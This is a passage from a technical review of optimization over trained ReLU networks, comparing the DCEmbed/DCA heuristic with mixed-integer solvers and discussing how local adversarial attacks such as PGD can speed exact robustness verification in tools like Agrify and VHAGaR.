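Much of DCEmbed's speed on large networks comes from the reduced formulation. Compared with representing the two convex parts separately, the reduced formulation lowered the average NPI by a factor of 2.5 to 3.2 at widths of 128 and 256, and by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5 at depths of four to six layers.

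In the water-treatment task, each sample has nine measured attributes, and a classifier with four hidden layers of 32 neurons predicts whether the water is drinkable. The solver can raise or lower the attributes, within a budget shared by all samples, to get the classifier to label as many samples as possible drinkable. With 800 samples, the tightened big-M model still had about 89,160 binary variables for neurons, plus 800 that record which samples pass. DCEmbed needs only those 800. Its score of 22.6 per cent is much better than the exact methods' scores, but it means DCEmbed was far from the best known solution for a considerable part of the run.

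The stochastic-programming task involves 16 yes-or-no decisions made before some uncertain quantities are known. A network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons predicts the later cost in each of up to 4,913 scenarios, and the solver minimises the immediate cost plus the average predicted cost. With 4,913 scenarios and a limit of 180 seconds, both DCEmbed and Gurobi ML reached the global optimum, which Sreekumar and colleagues had computed separately. The median time was 18.82 seconds for DCEmbed and 95.54 seconds for Gurobi ML. Both big-M versions, with and without tightened bounds, were still 4.81 per cent from the optimum at the time limit.

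DCEmbed's NPI on this task was 0.423 per cent, the same as if it had spent 0.76 seconds at the starting value and the rest of the run at the optimum. It took 18.82 seconds to reach the optimum, so most of the improvement came well before then.

Sreekumar and colleagues set Gurobi to look for good feasible solutions instead of proving optimality. This makes the comparison fairer to the exact methods, since proofs do not count toward the NPI, but it also means the times do not show how long a proof would take. DCEmbed cannot prove optimality. Sreekumar and colleagues call it a local heuristic and claim no guarantee of convergence or optimality, so they needed the separate computation to know that it had reached the optimum.

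### What carries over to the perturbation ball

The exact methods' scores of 100 per cent probably do not apply to fixed-ball search. In the quadratic programs, a solution counts only if it satisfies 30 non-convex network constraints, and a solver can use all its time searching for one. In fixed-ball search, every input in the ball is feasible, so exact search has an incumbent from the start. The distance form is closer to Sreekumar and colleagues' test, because an input must satisfy m(x) ≤ 0 to count.

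Exact search also has fewer undecided ReLUs to resolve in an attack than in the water-treatment problem. The water-treatment model contains 800 copies of a network with 128 ReLUs, or 102,400 in total, and tightening the bounds determined whether a ReLU was active or inactive for only about 13 per cent of them. In the small convolutional network that Tjeng and colleagues tested after adversarial training, bounds over a small ball of inputs determined this for about 89 per cent. An attack on one image also needs only one copy of the network.

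Of the three tasks, water treatment most resembles an attack, because the solver changes inputs until a classifier changes its prediction. But all 800 samples share one budget, so they must be solved together. If each sample had its own budget, as each image in an attack has its own perturbation ball, the problem would split into 800 independent problems with 128 ReLUs each, and exact search might do much better.

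PGD would also benefit from the simpler region. In the quadratic programs, it has to project onto the linear constraints at every step and penalise violations of the network constraints. Sreekumar and colleagues note that these projections can take a lot of computation and that poor numerical conditioning can slow PGD down. On a box, projection takes almost no time, and the network appears only in the objective. The gap between 7.97 and 0.72 per cent therefore probably overstates DCA's advantage as an attack. Part of the gap may come from PGD getting stuck at poor local solutions, which could happen on a box too, but the experiment does not separate this cause from slow projections.

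The savings from the reduced formulation are more likely to carry over to deep networks, because an attack on one uses the same inequalities and would also solve many subproblems in sequence. DCA could then be most useful on images where PGD has already failed from many starting points. The speed of a PGD step matters less on those images, and a longer step that accounts for the kinks in g might reach a different part of the ball.

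### A fair comparison

No published experiment appears to have run DCA and mixed-integer search on the same adversarial inputs. Such an experiment would need images for which we know whether an adversarial input exists. Using exact search, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD had missed an existing adversarial input for nearly 10 per cent of one digit network's test images. Without the exact results, nobody could have distinguished these images from those on which the network is robust.

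The test should include every image with a known adversarial input. If it included only images on which PGD had failed, PGD would score zero unless it ran again from new starting points. The test should also include images that exact search has proved robust, since any reported success on them would reveal an error.

Known adversarial inputs also expose false proofs. *FocusBranch* (2026) compares verifiers on attacks that may change only a few pixels. In its experiments, the verifier auto_LiRPA labelled some images as verified even though other methods had found adversarial inputs for them. The underlying method is sound, so the fault lay in the implementation. In the same experiments, Gurobi with the mixed-integer encoding verified no images on convolutional networks when three to six pixels could change. A test restricted to problems that exact search has solved would therefore favour small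 networks and exact search itself. Adding a second set of larger networks could correct for this. For that set, the test could report the gap between the best margin found and the best proven lower bound instead of the exact error.

A fair comparison also has to give every method the same problem, with the same ball of allowed perturbations and either the same target class or all the wrong classes. Fischetti and Jo chose the target digit by adding 5 to the true one, modulo 10, so a 2 had to be classified as a 7 and an 8 as a 3. Other researchers target the class with the second-highest score, which may be much easier to reach, so times for the two tasks are not comparable.

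The remaining rules concern time and scoring:

- **Time limit.** Each method gets the same number of seconds, including the time to compute bounds and build linear programs. Equal numbers of iterations would favour DCA. If a linear program takes half a second and a PGD step takes a millisecond, one DCA step competes with 500 PGD steps.
- **Hardware.** PGD can run many starting points in parallel on a GPU, while standard linear programming solvers usually run on ordinary processors. The test should report results both with and without a GPU.
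- **Starting points.** PGD and DCA begin from the same random inputs and restart until time runs out. A third entrant runs PGD for half the time and then DCA from PGD's best end points. Comparing it with PGD for the full time shows whether adding DCA is better than adding restarts.
- **Checks.** A forward pass confirms every adversarial input, and a separate program confirms that it lies in the ball.
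- **Scores.** The main score is the share of vulnerable images on which the method has succeeded by each point in time. A second score measures how far the lowest margin found is above the exact minimum.

The results should also list the images on which only one method succeeded. Two attacks with the same success rate can still be worth combining if they succeed on different images.

### Local attacks that speed up exact search

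An attacker can combine local and exact search. In the distance form, if local search finds an adversarial input at distance r from the original, the nearest one is at most r away, so exact search can ignore everything outside the ball of radius r. Restricting the search to this ball tightens the bounds on the neurons, so fewer of them need a binary variable.

The example margin shows how much the quality of the first adversarial input can matter. For r up to 0.8, the third neuron is always inactive, and the chords of the other two give a relaxed margin of 1 − r − 0.5x. The relaxed margin is zero or negative only if x is at least 2(1 − r), so 2(1 − r) is a lower bound on the distance.

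| Information from the local search | Radius r | Open neurons | Lower bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adversarial input at x = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Tie at x = 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |

DCA on the fixed-ball form gives x = 0.8, and CCP on the distance form gives x = 2/3. In the last row, the lower bound equals the distance already found, so the solver proves that x = 2/3 is optimal without splitting the problem.

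Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), built a tool called Agrify on this idea, with PGD as the local search. Agrify works in three stages:

1. PGD finds an adversarial input with as small a perturbation as it can, and the largest change to any coordinate becomes the radius.
2. Symbolic interval analysis bounds every neuron within that radius. It carries each neuron's dependence on the input through the layers, so that terms can cancel. In one of their illustrations, this narrows a neuron's range from between −7 and 5 to between −3 and 1.
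3. Gurobi solves the mixed-integer program for the smallest perturbation, with binary variables only for neurons that can still switch.

Zhu and colleagues report that Agrify is up to 69 times faster than three other complete verifiers, MIPVerify, Neurify and Venus, with the largest improvements on adversarially trained networks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of PGD, because Agrify also computes its bounds differently. MIPVerify can also use a smaller starting radius if the user supplies one. Its default radius of 1 covers every possible image when pixels range from 0 to 1.

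The smaller radius keeps the search exact only under two conditions. First, the network must assign PGD's input to the class that the exact search targets. By default, Agrify targets the class with the second-highest score. If PGD reached a different class, the nearest input of the target class might lie outside the radius, and the solver would find nothing even though the network is vulnerable. Second, the radius and the objective must use the same distance measure. In their worked example, Zhu and colleagues take the radius from the largest change to any coordinate but minimise the sum of the changes. An input with a small sum can still lie outside the radius if most of its change is in one coordinate.

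In the fixed-ball form, the region stays the same, and a local attack supplies an incumbent instead. When the goal is the exact minimum, a lower incumbent margin lets branch and bound discard more parts of the region. It helps less when the goal is only to decide whether the network is robust. The solver can then already discard any part whose lower bound is positive, so the incumbent helps only if its margin is negative, which immediately shows that the network is not robust.

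A local attack can also suggest neuron states. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, do this in VHAGaR, a verifier that considers all possible images instead of one perturbation ball. It searches for the largest lead a class can have on some image and still lose after a given kind of perturbation, such as blackening a few pixels. Its mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the perturbed image.

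VHAGaR's attack is a version of PGD that works on many images at once, trying to raise the class's lead on each original image while lowering it on the perturbed copy. The best result gives the solver a starting bound. VHAGaR then runs all the successful images through the network and gives the solver, as hints, the state each neuron takes on most of them. A hint only sets where the solver begins, so a wrong one slows the search but cannot remove the best solution. The branch-and-bound attack of Zhang and colleagues instead fixes the neurons on which its near misses agree, which shrinks the problem further but can exclude adversarial inputs.

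On a convolutional network with 540 neurons, the plain mixed-integer program still had a large gap between its bounds after ten minutes. With the attack and extra constraints linking the two copies of the network, the solver found the exact answer within 72 seconds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that these two additions together made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster across their experiments, which involved a harder problem than searching a single ball.

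DCA could replace PGD in either tool or start from PGD's result. A forward pass on DCA's final input gives a state for every neuron, as the hints require, and CCP can reduce the radius by moving an adversarial input closer to the original. This reduces total time only if it shortens the exact search by more than the time it takes. The measured speed-ups all come from PGD, which finds its first adversarial input quickly, so DCA would have to find a closer input or a lower margin to make up for its extra time.
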